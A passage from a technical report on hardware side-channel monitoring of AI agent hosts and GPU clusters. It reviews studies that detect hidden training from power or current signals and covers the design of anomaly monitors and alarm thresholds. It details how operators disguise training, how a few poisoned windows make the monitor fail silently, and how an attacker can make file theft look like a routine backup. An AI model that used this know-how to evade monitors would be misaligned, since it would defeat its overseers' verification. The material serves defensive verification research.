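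A sensor on the host's own chip removes the need to attach a probe, but its readings are less independent of the host. In *Attestation Waves*, Delgado-Lozano, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) recognised programs from small changes in supply voltage, measured by a converter on the same chip as the processor. The readings pass through the machine under test, so the design needs a trusted execution environment to protect them. In the experiment, the Linux kernel stood in for that environment, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could have changed the readings.

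### Telling training from inference on one GPU

A GPU that trains a language model repeats three steps. The forward pass calculates the model's output, the backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and the optimiser update applies the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimiser update mainly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this drop is the most useful signal for distinguishing training from inference.

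The researchers clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to the changing magnetic field around a wire, onto the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The coil registers fluctuations above 34 cycles per second but not steady current, so it cannot measure how much energy the GPU used. Each of the 930 ordinary recordings lasts five seconds, with about ten million readings per second. The recordings cover 17 language models, each performing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

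A random forest first classified each recording as AI work or not, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training. Accuracy was still 94.6% at a slower rate of about 38,000 readings per second, so a much cheaper recorder might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The table shows the share of training recordings that the detector caught. The ranges reflect variation across the 17 models.

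| Recordings | Trained on no disguises | Trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

A new disguise is therefore a bigger problem for the detector than a new model. The extra rule looks for the short drop in current during the optimiser update, which the forest can miss because it summarises the whole five seconds. It calculates

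depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level)

and changes the label from inference to training if the drop is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies. For the hardest disguise, the typical depth was about 0.68, well above thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47. The rule is impressive, but its designers knew which disguise they wanted to catch. They also chose the threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their own recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it did cause some.

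The disguises reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%, so a 30-day run would take about 42 to 97 days. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that evading an outside probe, unlike evading on-chip telemetry, requires substantially changing how the workload runs. The probe can therefore slow a disguised run even when it does not detect it.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about agent hosts. It used a single GPU, and each recording contained one workload running in a loop. The inference recordings covered only the processing of input text, not the word-by-word generation of a reply, which is a large part of what an agent's model does. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, so a run whose updates are more than five seconds apart would need a longer recording.

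### The rhythm of training in a facility's power

Fitting a probe to every GPU would be a large job in a data centre with thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a large training run could instead be detected with one meter on the building's supply.

In a training run, many GPUs calculate at the same time, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. Each cycle takes roughly one second, and calculation takes up 55% to 80% of it. Because the GPUs work in step, their power swings add up to one large swing at the meter. Inference requests start and finish at different times, so their combined power normally has no regular rhythm.

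All the power traces in Kimpson and colleagues' study are simulated. Their training model draws on published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Suitable data is hard to find, and Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) note in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* that the largest operators rarely disclose their facilities' loads. Vercellino and colleagues' public recordings, from jobs on up to 16 GPU servers, have a reading every 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough to show a one-second rhythm. However, the readings come from software on the servers, and the paper's facility-level figures come from a model.

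The training rhythm also wanders, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or congested link can delay the whole run. A test for one fixed frequency would lose it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, which works as follows:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
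2. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Each frequency's contrast, *L*, is the logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median.
3. It picks one frequency per frame to form a path. A path earns the contrast of each frequency it passes through and loses one point for every step up or down between frames.
4. It finds the best-scoring path and compares the score with a threshold.

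For *N* frames, the score is

*V* = (total *L* along the path − number of frequency steps) / *N*

Suppose the training rhythm speeds up by one step. If the contrast is 2.5 at the new frequency and 0.5 at the old one, following the change adds 2 points and incurs a 1-point penalty, so the best path follows it. During inference, the strongest frequency in the power signal jumps at random, and the penalties for following it are too large. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

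When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training windows and gave false alarms on 1% of windows without a large training run. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training windows when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately.

### Why a one-second average erases the rhythm

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. To see why the averaging time matters, suppose a cluster draws 10 megawatts for 0.7 seconds, then 7 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, and repeats this indefinitely. Any one-second stretch contains exactly 0.7 seconds at the higher level and 0.3 seconds at the lower one, wherever it starts. Every one-second average is therefore

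0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 megawatts

and the meter shows a flat line. More generally, if power rises and falls smoothly *f* times per second and the meter averages over *τ* seconds, the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

At *f* = 1 and *τ* = 1, the numerator is sin(π), which is zero. The table gives other cases.

| Averaging time | 0.5 cycles per second | 1 cycle per second | 1.5 cycles per second |
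|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | nearly 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |

Slower and faster rhythms remain partly visible in one-second averages, which helps explain why the tracker still detected 32% of training windows with a meter that reports these averages.

Taking only one reading per second causes a similar problem, even if each reading is instantaneous. A one-second rhythm is at the same point in its cycle at every reading, so it looks constant, and detection fell to 33%. At two readings per second, a rhythm of 1.3 cycles per second looks like one of 0.7, but the tracker can still detect it at that lower frequency. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would remove the faster rhythms, so it would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole range.

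### Detection over five minutes and over a day

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of windows.

A training run spans many five-minute windows, but a verifier can't act on the first alarm. A day contains 288 windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. The researchers instead combined the evidence from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for honest work. They designed the test to keep false alarms to 0.1% per run, and it raised three in 2,000 simulated honest days.

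Against the most effective disguise, the combined test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not necessarily catch the rest, because each run kept its own basic rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the tracker flagged only 1% to 7% of windows. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average.

That disguise did not reduce throughput, but it made training less effective. In a test with a 30-million-parameter language model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the penalty is similar for the largest models.

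An alarm also does not prove that training took place. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a repetitive non-AI program, a GPU's power controller and inference requests sent at regular intervals. Their detectors labelled at least 97% of each load as training. An operator could also install batteries that smooth the power draw that the meter records, perhaps legitimately, to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs, or on the batteries.

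The tracker is also poorly suited to a single agent host. On one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, power draw was about 370 watts and varied by only around 0.4% with the training rhythm, because a single GPU does not pause to exchange results with others.

### How much hidden computation a power reading cannot exclude

Every operation takes energy, so meter readings might put an upper bound on the amount of hidden work without identifying it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how tight that bound is when the operator is trying to cheat.

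The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. Dividing the earlier formula for switching power by the number of operations per second gives the energy per operation, which no longer includes the clock frequency but still depends on the voltage, the circuits in use and the share of them that switch. On an A100, this energy ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding data. Even when the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit number format, the energy per operation can range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

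Suppose the GPU performs *D* declared operations at a cost of *a* each and *H* hidden operations at a cost of *b* each. With *E*₀ for overhead such as idle power, the total energy is

*E* = *aD* + *bH* + *E*₀

The verifier sees only *E*, and has to accept any total that honest work could explain, up to *a*max · *D* + *E*₀max. A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps overhead low and spends the difference on hidden work:

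*H* ≤ [(*a*max − *a*min) · *D* + (*E*₀max − *E*₀min)] / *b*

The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. Let *M* be the number of operations the GPU could perform in the whole period at full speed in the declared format, and let *u* = *D* / *M* be the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. If the hidden work's format is *g* times faster, then

*H* / *M* ≤ (1 − *u*) · *g*

The smaller of the two limits applies. For example, suppose the declared 16-bit work uses half the machine, and the hidden work uses an 8-bit format that is twice as fast. The capacity limit is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. For the energy limit, the cheapest hidden operation costs 0.51 picojoules, and overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and that many hidden operations would take about 159 watts. The energy limit is therefore

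0.5 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / 159 ≈ 1.33

Capacity is the tighter limit, so *H* / *M* can be as high as 1. The meter therefore cannot rule out that the GPU performed as many hidden operations as it could have performed if it had spent the whole period on declared work. That is twice the declared number, although 8-bit operations are less precise.

The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of the machine, where the two limits are equal at 1.16. This figure may overstate how much a cheater can hide, because it assumes the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran real workloads on an A100, and hid computation worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run. The true worst case for that GPU is between 0.41 and 1.16, or about 12 to 35 days of full-speed work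 over a 30-day period.

The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. Each row below keeps the knowledge from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden computation that power cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work used a 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same known conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two sample language-model layers | 0.071 |
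| The GPU was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold card | 0.059 |

A limit of 0.059 would allow less than two days of hidden work in 30, but re-running the work lowers the limit only if the verifier knows the original clock speed and where the data was in memory. No method for observing the clock is ready for use, and without the clock speed, the limit stays at around 1. The value of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's and operator's GPUs differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2% to 3% between GPUs of the same model, which supports the assumption for identical hardware, but they did not test other models.

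The third row depends on what the operator wants to compute. Raising the minimum energy for a hidden operation from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules is reasonable if the hidden work resembles the two measured layers, but other useful work may need less energy. All the results assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm. The measurements come from the GPU's own energy counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty because it also records cooling and power conversion losses.

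### What each sensor position reveals about an agent host

Suppose the attacker's shell command makes the processor draw an extra 20 watts for 3 seconds. On a small host that normally draws 100 watts, this is a 20% increase at the outlet. On a GPU server drawing 8 kilowatts, it is 0.25%, and at the meter of a 10-megawatt data centre it is 0.0002%.

| Sensor position | What it can help to establish | The extra shell command |
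|---|---|---|
| Wall outlet | Whether a machine with a few regular jobs is doing something unusual | Perhaps visible on a small, quiet host, but hard to tell from a legitimate tool |
| Processor's supply wires | Whether a known checking program ran without extra instructions | Probably the largest relative change, but untested on agent tools |
| GPU's supply cable | Whether the GPU is training, performing inference or doing other work | Invisible, because the command runs on the main processor |
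| Data centre's supply | Whether a large group of GPUs is working in a regular rhythm | Far too small to notice |

If the language model runs on a remote server, the useful places to measure power are the outlet and the processor's supply, and a gateway's record of tool calls becomes important. A burst of power when the record shows no call in progress would deserve investigation, although a software update could also cause one.

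If the model runs on the host, a probe on the GPU's cable could also help detect training on the GPU, but it cannot show whether inference is serving the agent or someone else. A verifier could compare the times of GPU activity with a trusted record of the agent's requests to the model, but the H200 recordings do not test this because they contain neither generated replies nor the pauses between an agent's requests.

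## Recording reference behaviour and testing the monitor

A verifier can learn little from a trace of current or radio noise without reference recordings to compare it with. It can record both permitted and forbidden activity and train a classifier to tell them apart, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with the H200. Alternatively, it can record only declared work and use a one-class model to flag whatever looks different.

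### What each kind of detector needs

A classifier needs labelled examples of the activity it is supposed to catch, including disguised versions. Rahman and Tajdari built 59 disguised training workloads and 34 ordinary ones. When they withheld each of their 20 families of evasion in turn, detection was still below 90% for five. A classifier also has to work on the machine it will monitor. Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU model were more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on consumer cards often fell below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

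A determined operator can make training harder to distinguish from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a chip that is 40% busy during training and 20% busy during inference. An operator could slow training to match inference. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a government might well accept.

The same report proposes recording "signatures" of permitted work on the operator's own machines. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that a declared workload is running and take readings. They need to see the code again only if later readings depart from the signature or the operator introduces a new workload. To avoid detection, hidden training then has to resemble one of a few specific workloads rather than just look unlike ordinary training.

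Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a similar choice for nuclear inspectors. An attribute test checks for properties that any warhead should have, such as more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template test compares an object's radiation with a fingerprint taken from a reference warhead. Specialists generally consider template tests harder to cheat, but the most fundamental difficulty is proving that the reference warhead was real.

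A one-class model has the same weakness. It works only if the recordings contain all legitimate work and nothing else, and if unauthorised work produces a signal unlike any of those recorded.

### A detector built from declared work alone

In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a signature check that uses measurements from outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 in 62 runs. Every AI workload used the same 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was prefill (reading a prompt), decode (generating a reply one token at a time) and idling.

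He built and ran the monitor as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduce each to 25 features that describe the shape of the signal but not its overall strength.
2. Fit an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work, or about 57 minutes. These recordings are called the fit.
3. On another day, record 340 more windows, half decode and half idle. Set the alarm threshold so that 5% of these windows score above it. These recordings are called the threshold set, and together with the fit they make up the reference.
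4. During monitoring, score a new window every second. Start an alarm when three of the last five windows are above the threshold, and end it after five in a row are below.

An isolation forest measures how easily a window can be separated from the declared ones. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of declared windows, picks a feature at random, splits the sample at a random value of that feature, and repeats the process on each part. A typical window has many close neighbours, so it takes many splits to isolate. An unusual one takes few. The score is

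*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size. With the software's default sample of 256 windows, *c* is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and Kimpson's threshold of 0.629 flags windows that take fewer than about 6.9.

The forest was fitted without any examples of training, but Kimpson adapted its 25 features from those of Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen theirs because they separate training from inference. A verifier looking for an unspecified attack on an agent host would not know in advance which features separate the attack from normal operation.

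### Results with a complete reference

Kimpson disguised training in five ways. He alternated it with inference, ran it beside inference as a second process (co-location), varied its timing, padded it, and lowered the GPU's power limit. The monitor flagged every co-located window and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

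The test day also contained 192 training episodes, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, that alternated with declared inference. Kimpson left out four that the recordings cut short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. He counted these as detections because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes, and calculated the median delay from the remaining 141. He did not test co-located training in this way.

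The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so the result is a good sign for an idle machine. It is weak evidence about a busy one because the GPU was decoding for less than half an hour and the test day included no prefill. With so little data, the false-alarm rate during decoding could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the 95% upper limit).

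The margin was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The hardest training to detect was a co-located run in which neither process paused for the other, and its lowest score was 0.658. Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold to see how much it depended on them, and the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

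A classifier trained on the same GPU did nearly as well. It detected all 188 episodes and every co-located window, but only 76% of windows in one run with disguised timing. It also raised three false alarms during the half-hour of decoding. However, this classifier had also been trained on recordings of the declared work. Kimpson trained another classifier with the same GPU and probe, but on separate recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design. This second classifier caught 0.6% of the hardest co-located run and flagged every window of declared prefill.

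Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's data also gave conflicting results. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all the co-located runs but flagged all of the prefill. Without those examples, the classifier flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed the hardest run completely. Kimpson warns against using these comparisons to rank the two approaches, because the workloads and recording sessions differed. The comparisons do suggest that recording the right declared work matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

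### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then deliberately damaged the reference. He calls a failure loud if the monitor raises alarms on declared work, because the verifier can see that something is wrong. He calls it silent if the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
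| Idle and prefill missing from both the fit and the threshold set | Flagged all co-located windows | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle and prefill missing from the fit, but idle present in the threshold set | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| 18 windows of training added to the threshold set | Missed the hardest co-located run | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
| 50 windows of training added to the fit | Missed an ordinary training run | No increase in flags | Silent |

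The first fault can arise from an honest mistake. An inspector might record the GPU during decode but forget to record it while idle. The monitor would then be useless, though the problem would be obvious.

The second fault is the same, except that the inspector includes idle data when setting the threshold. The forest was trained only on decode, so it gives idle high scores. Idle is half of the threshold set and fills the top 5% of scores, which raises the threshold to 0.786. All the hidden training scores below that. Prefill does too, so the monitor no longer raises the alarms that would have shown that prefill was missing from the reference.

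An operator who wants to raise the threshold can do so with very little training. If the threshold set has *n* honest windows and the operator slips in *k* windows of training, the training fills the top share *α* of scores once *k* / (*n* + *k*) reaches *α*, or

*k* ≥ *αn* / (1 − *α*)

With 340 honest windows and *α* at 5%, this gives 17.9, and Kimpson found that 18 windows were enough to corrupt the reference. That is 90 seconds of training in a recording of about half an hour. At an *α* of 1%, four windows, or 20 seconds, are enough. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore makes the reference easier to corrupt.

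If the fit includes training data, the forest learns to treat training as normal. Fifty windows of training data, or about four minutes, made the monitor fail to flag a full fine-tuning run that was not in the fit, though it still flagged every window of a run that used low-rank adaptation. The co-located run that was hardest to hide took 1,000 windows, or 60% of the fit. These experiments used Kimpson's own training runs, and an operator who designed the contamination carefully might need fewer windows.

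An intruder could do the same to an agent host. If the attacker in the running example already controls the machine during the recording and keeps packing folders into archives, creating the stolen archive will later look like normal work.

### A procedure for recording and testing

The verifier should start by controlling what runs during the recording. A company's own security team can reinstall the host from a known-good copy, check it by remote attestation, cut its connection to outside networks and run each permitted skill from a script. Skills that need a website or a remote model can use a test server that the team controls.

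An inspector who distrusts the operator has a harder job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says nobody knows how much access inspectors need to be sure that the code they see is the code that is running. It suggests that they might have to live on site, with limited communication home so that they cannot pass on secrets. Yan and Glaser describe choosing the reference warhead at random from deployed weapons. An inspector could likewise choose machines and recording times at random, so that the operator cannot stage the behaviour being recorded. But this does not help if the hidden work runs on every machine all the time.

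The recordings must cover every declared workload, in both the fit set and the threshold set. Kimpson's threshold set had no prefill, so he could not show how the monitor would treat new prefill recordings. The recordings must also cover starts and stops. Across five decode runs, the monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its run. For an agent host, the recordings would also need to include failed tool calls, retries, waits for the model, log rotation and software updates.

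Recording should span several days. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. The gap suggests that the signal changes from day to day, but the figures exaggerate the problem for a normal reference because these references were much shorter than the main one and used a different rule for flagging. Idle also varied in the main test, where the monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on the day Kimpson set the threshold and 0.1% the day before.

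The verifier should use the same probe and recorder throughout. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure correctly, and such frequencies show up as false lower ones. This hardly affected the recordings of training, but he estimated that when the GPU was idle, the false signal could have been up to 13 times stronger than the real one. A different recorder might therefore make a GPU that really is idle look suspicious.

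Before relying on the monitor, the verifier needs to test it on legitimate recordings that were not used to build it. These should be whole sessions set aside for testing, because neighbouring windows from one session are too similar to be a fair test. When prefill was included in the fit, Kimpson's monitor flagged 1 of 170 prefill windows, but those same windows had been used to fit it.

The verifier cannot detect a silent failure from recordings of legitimate work alone, so it also needs positive controls, which are deliberate runs of work known to be unauthorised. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary, undisguised training. The monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17% of it, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

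But a control that is easy to detect can give false reassurance. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed every window of the hardest co-located run. A control should resemble declared work as closely as the activity it represents does. In the running example, packing a small folder into an archive for about three seconds between the summary and the email, while the agent carries on as usual, would be a better control than crashing the processor with a heavy calculation.

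The verifier also needs enough controls. If the monitor detects all of *n* independent controls, the verifier can be 95% confident that its detection rate for that kind of activity is at least

0.05^(1/*n*)

If the monitor detects all ten controls in a test, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 74%. To conclude that the rate is at least 95%, the monitor would have to detect 59 out of 59. The verifier should vary the size and timing of the controls, and repeat them after any change to the reference or to the host's software.

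### Why the same approach failed on agent skills

Gan and colleagues tried anomaly detectors on radio recordings of agent skills and got results close to chance. One of the detectors was an isolation forest, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why Kimpson's monitor did so much better.

The difference in the declared work is probably the main reason. Kimpson's three workloads differ widely from one another, which shows that a one-class model can handle some variety. But each is steady and repetitive, and none includes the optimiser update that makes training distinctive. Undeclared programs unrelated to AI also scored outside the reference, so the three workloads seem to cover a small part of the range of signals a GPU can produce. Gan and colleagues' 16 legitimate skills are far more varied, and a malicious command uses the same parts of the machine as they do. For example, archiving a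 stolen folder may be physically almost identical to making a legitimate backup.

A longer list of permitted skills can make attacks harder to detect. As a rough illustration, suppose an attack has a 5% chance of resembling any given permitted skill, independently of the others. The chance that it resembles none of *m* permitted skills is then 0.95^*m*, which is 86% for three skills and 44% for 16. The 5% is invented, and a real attacker would do better by choosing a method that resembles a permitted skill.

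Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, narrow the declared work even further, to one standard workload that each chip runs while they measure its power. They use this to screen microcontrollers, which are small single-chip computers, for tampering before installation. They train two neural networks on genuine chips only, because realistic examples of attacks may be unavailable or incomplete. One network produces imitation power traces, and the other learns to tell them from real ones and then serves as the detector. A verifier can impose a standard workload on a part awaiting inspection, but an agent host has to keep running its normal work.

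The sensors also differed. Kimpson's coil measured the current in one cable, while the laptop's radio signal drifted between recording cycles and shifted with the processor's speed. A one-class model has to accept that variation as normal, so it is more likely to accept an attack too. The detector also had only half a second of signal in each window, compared with Kimpson's five seconds.

No experiment has separated these explanations. A useful one would put a current probe on an agent host's processor supply, record three permitted skills, and then add more one at a time, up to 16, while repeating the same attacks. If detection stayed high throughout, the radio signal was probably the main problem, but if detection fell steadily as skills were added, the main problem was probably the variety of declared work.

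### Restricting an agent's skills to make monitoring easier

Kimpson suggests handling open-ended behaviour with an agreement that obliges the operator to declare everything it runs, so that any undeclared work counts as an anomaly. The operator of an agent host can similarly permit only a short list of skills. An attacker with kernel control can ignore the list, but the list still helps the verifier by limiting what the monitor has to accept as normal.

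A short list of permitted skills is not enough if those skills resemble the attacks that worry the verifier. In the running example, if the agent may back up files, an attacker can pack the folder into an archive and make it look like a routine backup. The operator could move backups to another machine, or allow them only at a fixed time each night, with the schedule stored where the host cannot change it. A general-purpose shell is worse because it can produce almost any pattern of activity, so very little would count as unusual.

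Running skills one at a time also helps, because two skills that overlap produce a combined signal that may match neither recording. If skills could overlap, the verifier would have to record every pair that might occur, and five skills can form 10 pairs while 16 can form 120. Software updates need a fixed slot for the same reason, followed by new recordings if they change how a skill runs.

These restrictions make an agent less useful and would probably not suit a personal assistant whose owner asks for something different each time. An operator with both varied and repetitive work could put the sensitive, repetitive tasks on a separate host and monitor that one closely. The operator would still need a gateway there to check recipients and file names, because an attacker could misuse a permitted skill.

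If the language model runs on the host, the GPU may be the easiest part to monitor. An agent that uses one fixed model gives the GPU much the same declared work (prefill, decode and idling) as in Kimpson's test. The signature check could then test for hidden training, although prompts of varying length and simultaneous requests would need their own recordings. Kimpson also tested only one small model. The main processor would still need its own sensor and reference.

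## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alarms

A monitor scores each record or time window, and the verifier sets the threshold score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unauthorised work but also flags more legitimate work. In ClawGuard's main test, one threshold caught every attack and flagged 1.16% of normal records, while a stricter one caught about 99% and flagged at most 1%. To choose between the two, the verifier needs to know how many records the host produces each day and how many are likely to be hostile, neither of which a test set provides.

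### From a rate to a day's alarms

ClawGuard's attack records last 20 seconds, so a monitor that records continuously produces

86,400 / 20 = 4,320 records a day

A false-positive rate of 1.16% then gives about 50 false alarms a day. The 30% rate that Gan and colleagues measured on their second pair of frequencies gives about 1,300. The stricter threshold gives at most 43, so the verifier would avoid about seven false alarms a day but would miss one attack in 100.

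These figures assume one host, monitored around the clock, whose legitimate work resembles the test's normal records. That assumption is weakest for the 30% rate, because those records came from an idle laptop, and the rate for a working one might be higher or lower.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that a security analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes. At that rate, 50 alarms take about four hours to check and 1,300 take about 108 hours. A radio alarm would probably take longer than five minutes because it doesn't include a file name or network address.

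A false-positive rate also means little without its unit, such as packets or time windows. Erbacher gives the example of a network monitor that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a lower rate than ClawGuard's 1.16%. At a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, the monitor would raise some 443,000 false alarms an hour and keep nearly 37,000 analysts busy on every shift. If a monitor judged each of ClawGuard's half-second windows separately, with a new one starting every quarter of a second, a 1.16% rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day.

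Erbacher found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. The table applies three of their definitions to ClawGuard's main test, in which it detected all 1,650 attacks and raised about 118 false alarms.

| What "false alarm rate" means | ClawGuard's result |
|---|---|
| Share of normal records that the monitor flags | 1.16% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 6.7% |
| Share of attacks that the monitor misses | 0% |

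Only the first can be multiplied by the number of legitimate records in a day.

### How often an alarm is right

People often judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because of this fallacy, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

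Let *p* be the share of records that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If one record in 10,000 is hostile and the monitor catches all of them, a false-positive rate of 1.16% gives

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0116) ≈ 0.0085

so an alarm is right about 0.85% of the time, or once in 117 alarms. In ClawGuard's test set, 14% of the records were attacks, and 93% of the alarms were right. The detector is the same in both calculations.

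| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,300 | 0.03% |
| 1.16% | 50 | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 50% |

One hostile record in 10,000 is a high rate. At one every 2.3 days, it would fit a host under persistent attack. A host with one hostile record a year would produce about 18,000 false alarms for each real one.

By the same formula, raising the detection rate helps little. At a false-positive rate of 1.16%, going from 90% to 100% detection increases the share of correct alarms only from 0.77% to 0.85%. Halving the false-positive rate almost doubles that share.

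A very low false-alarm rate is hard to prove, however. If a monitor raises no alarms on *n* independent legitimate records, the verifier can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 legitimate records without a false alarm, or a week of continuous recording. ClawGuard's 10,150 normal records would have been too few even if the monitor had flagged none of them.

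An alarm that is right only 0.85% of the time is still informative if it raises the estimated probability of an attack 85-fold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses "waiting-time" policies as a way to resolve this dilemma.

### Waiting for several flags

Kimpson's requirement of three flags in five windows is a persistence rule. If false flags were independent, the chance of three or more in five would be

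10*f*³(1 − *f*)² + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵

Requiring a detection to persist greatly reduces false alarms if the detector's false-positive rate is already low, but helps little if the rate is high. For 20-second records with a false-positive rate of 1.16%, the chance that false positives alone meet the persistence rule is about 0.0015%, which reduces false alarms from 50 a day to one every 15 days. With a false-positive rate of 30%, the chance is 16%, so false positives would still meet the rule about 700 times a day.

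The rule also improves detection of long activity. If the monitor flags each hostile record with a probability of 90%, it flags at least three out of five about 99% of the time. But the attacker's three-second shell command in the running example falls in one record, or two if it straddles a boundary, so it can't produce three flags by itself. A persistence rule over 20-second records therefore suits hidden training much better than file theft, and even for hidden training the alarm comes at least 40 seconds after the first flag.

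Shorter windows would catch shorter activity, but their flags would be less independent. Kimpson's five-second windows start one second apart, so a single brief disturbance falls within five windows in a row and can set off an alarm by itself. His results suggest that false flags cluster. With 0.1% of idle windows flagged, independent errors would have produced about 0.0003 false alarms in 8.35 hours of idling, but one occurred. Kimpson also tried rules ranging from two flags in three windows to five in five. All of them caught every training episode, and none raised more than two alarms during declared text generation or four during idling, so the choice of rule mattered little on his data.

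A verifier should record both the number of alarms and how long they last. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's monitor raised only four alarms but was in alarm almost continuously. A monitor that did the same during legitimate work would be nearly useless, but a verifier who only counted alarms could miss this.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the verifier adds a current probe that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate records. These are invented figures, since nobody has tested such a pair on an agent host. If the verifier requires both sensors to agree and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

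false positives: 0.0116 × 0.05 = 0.058%
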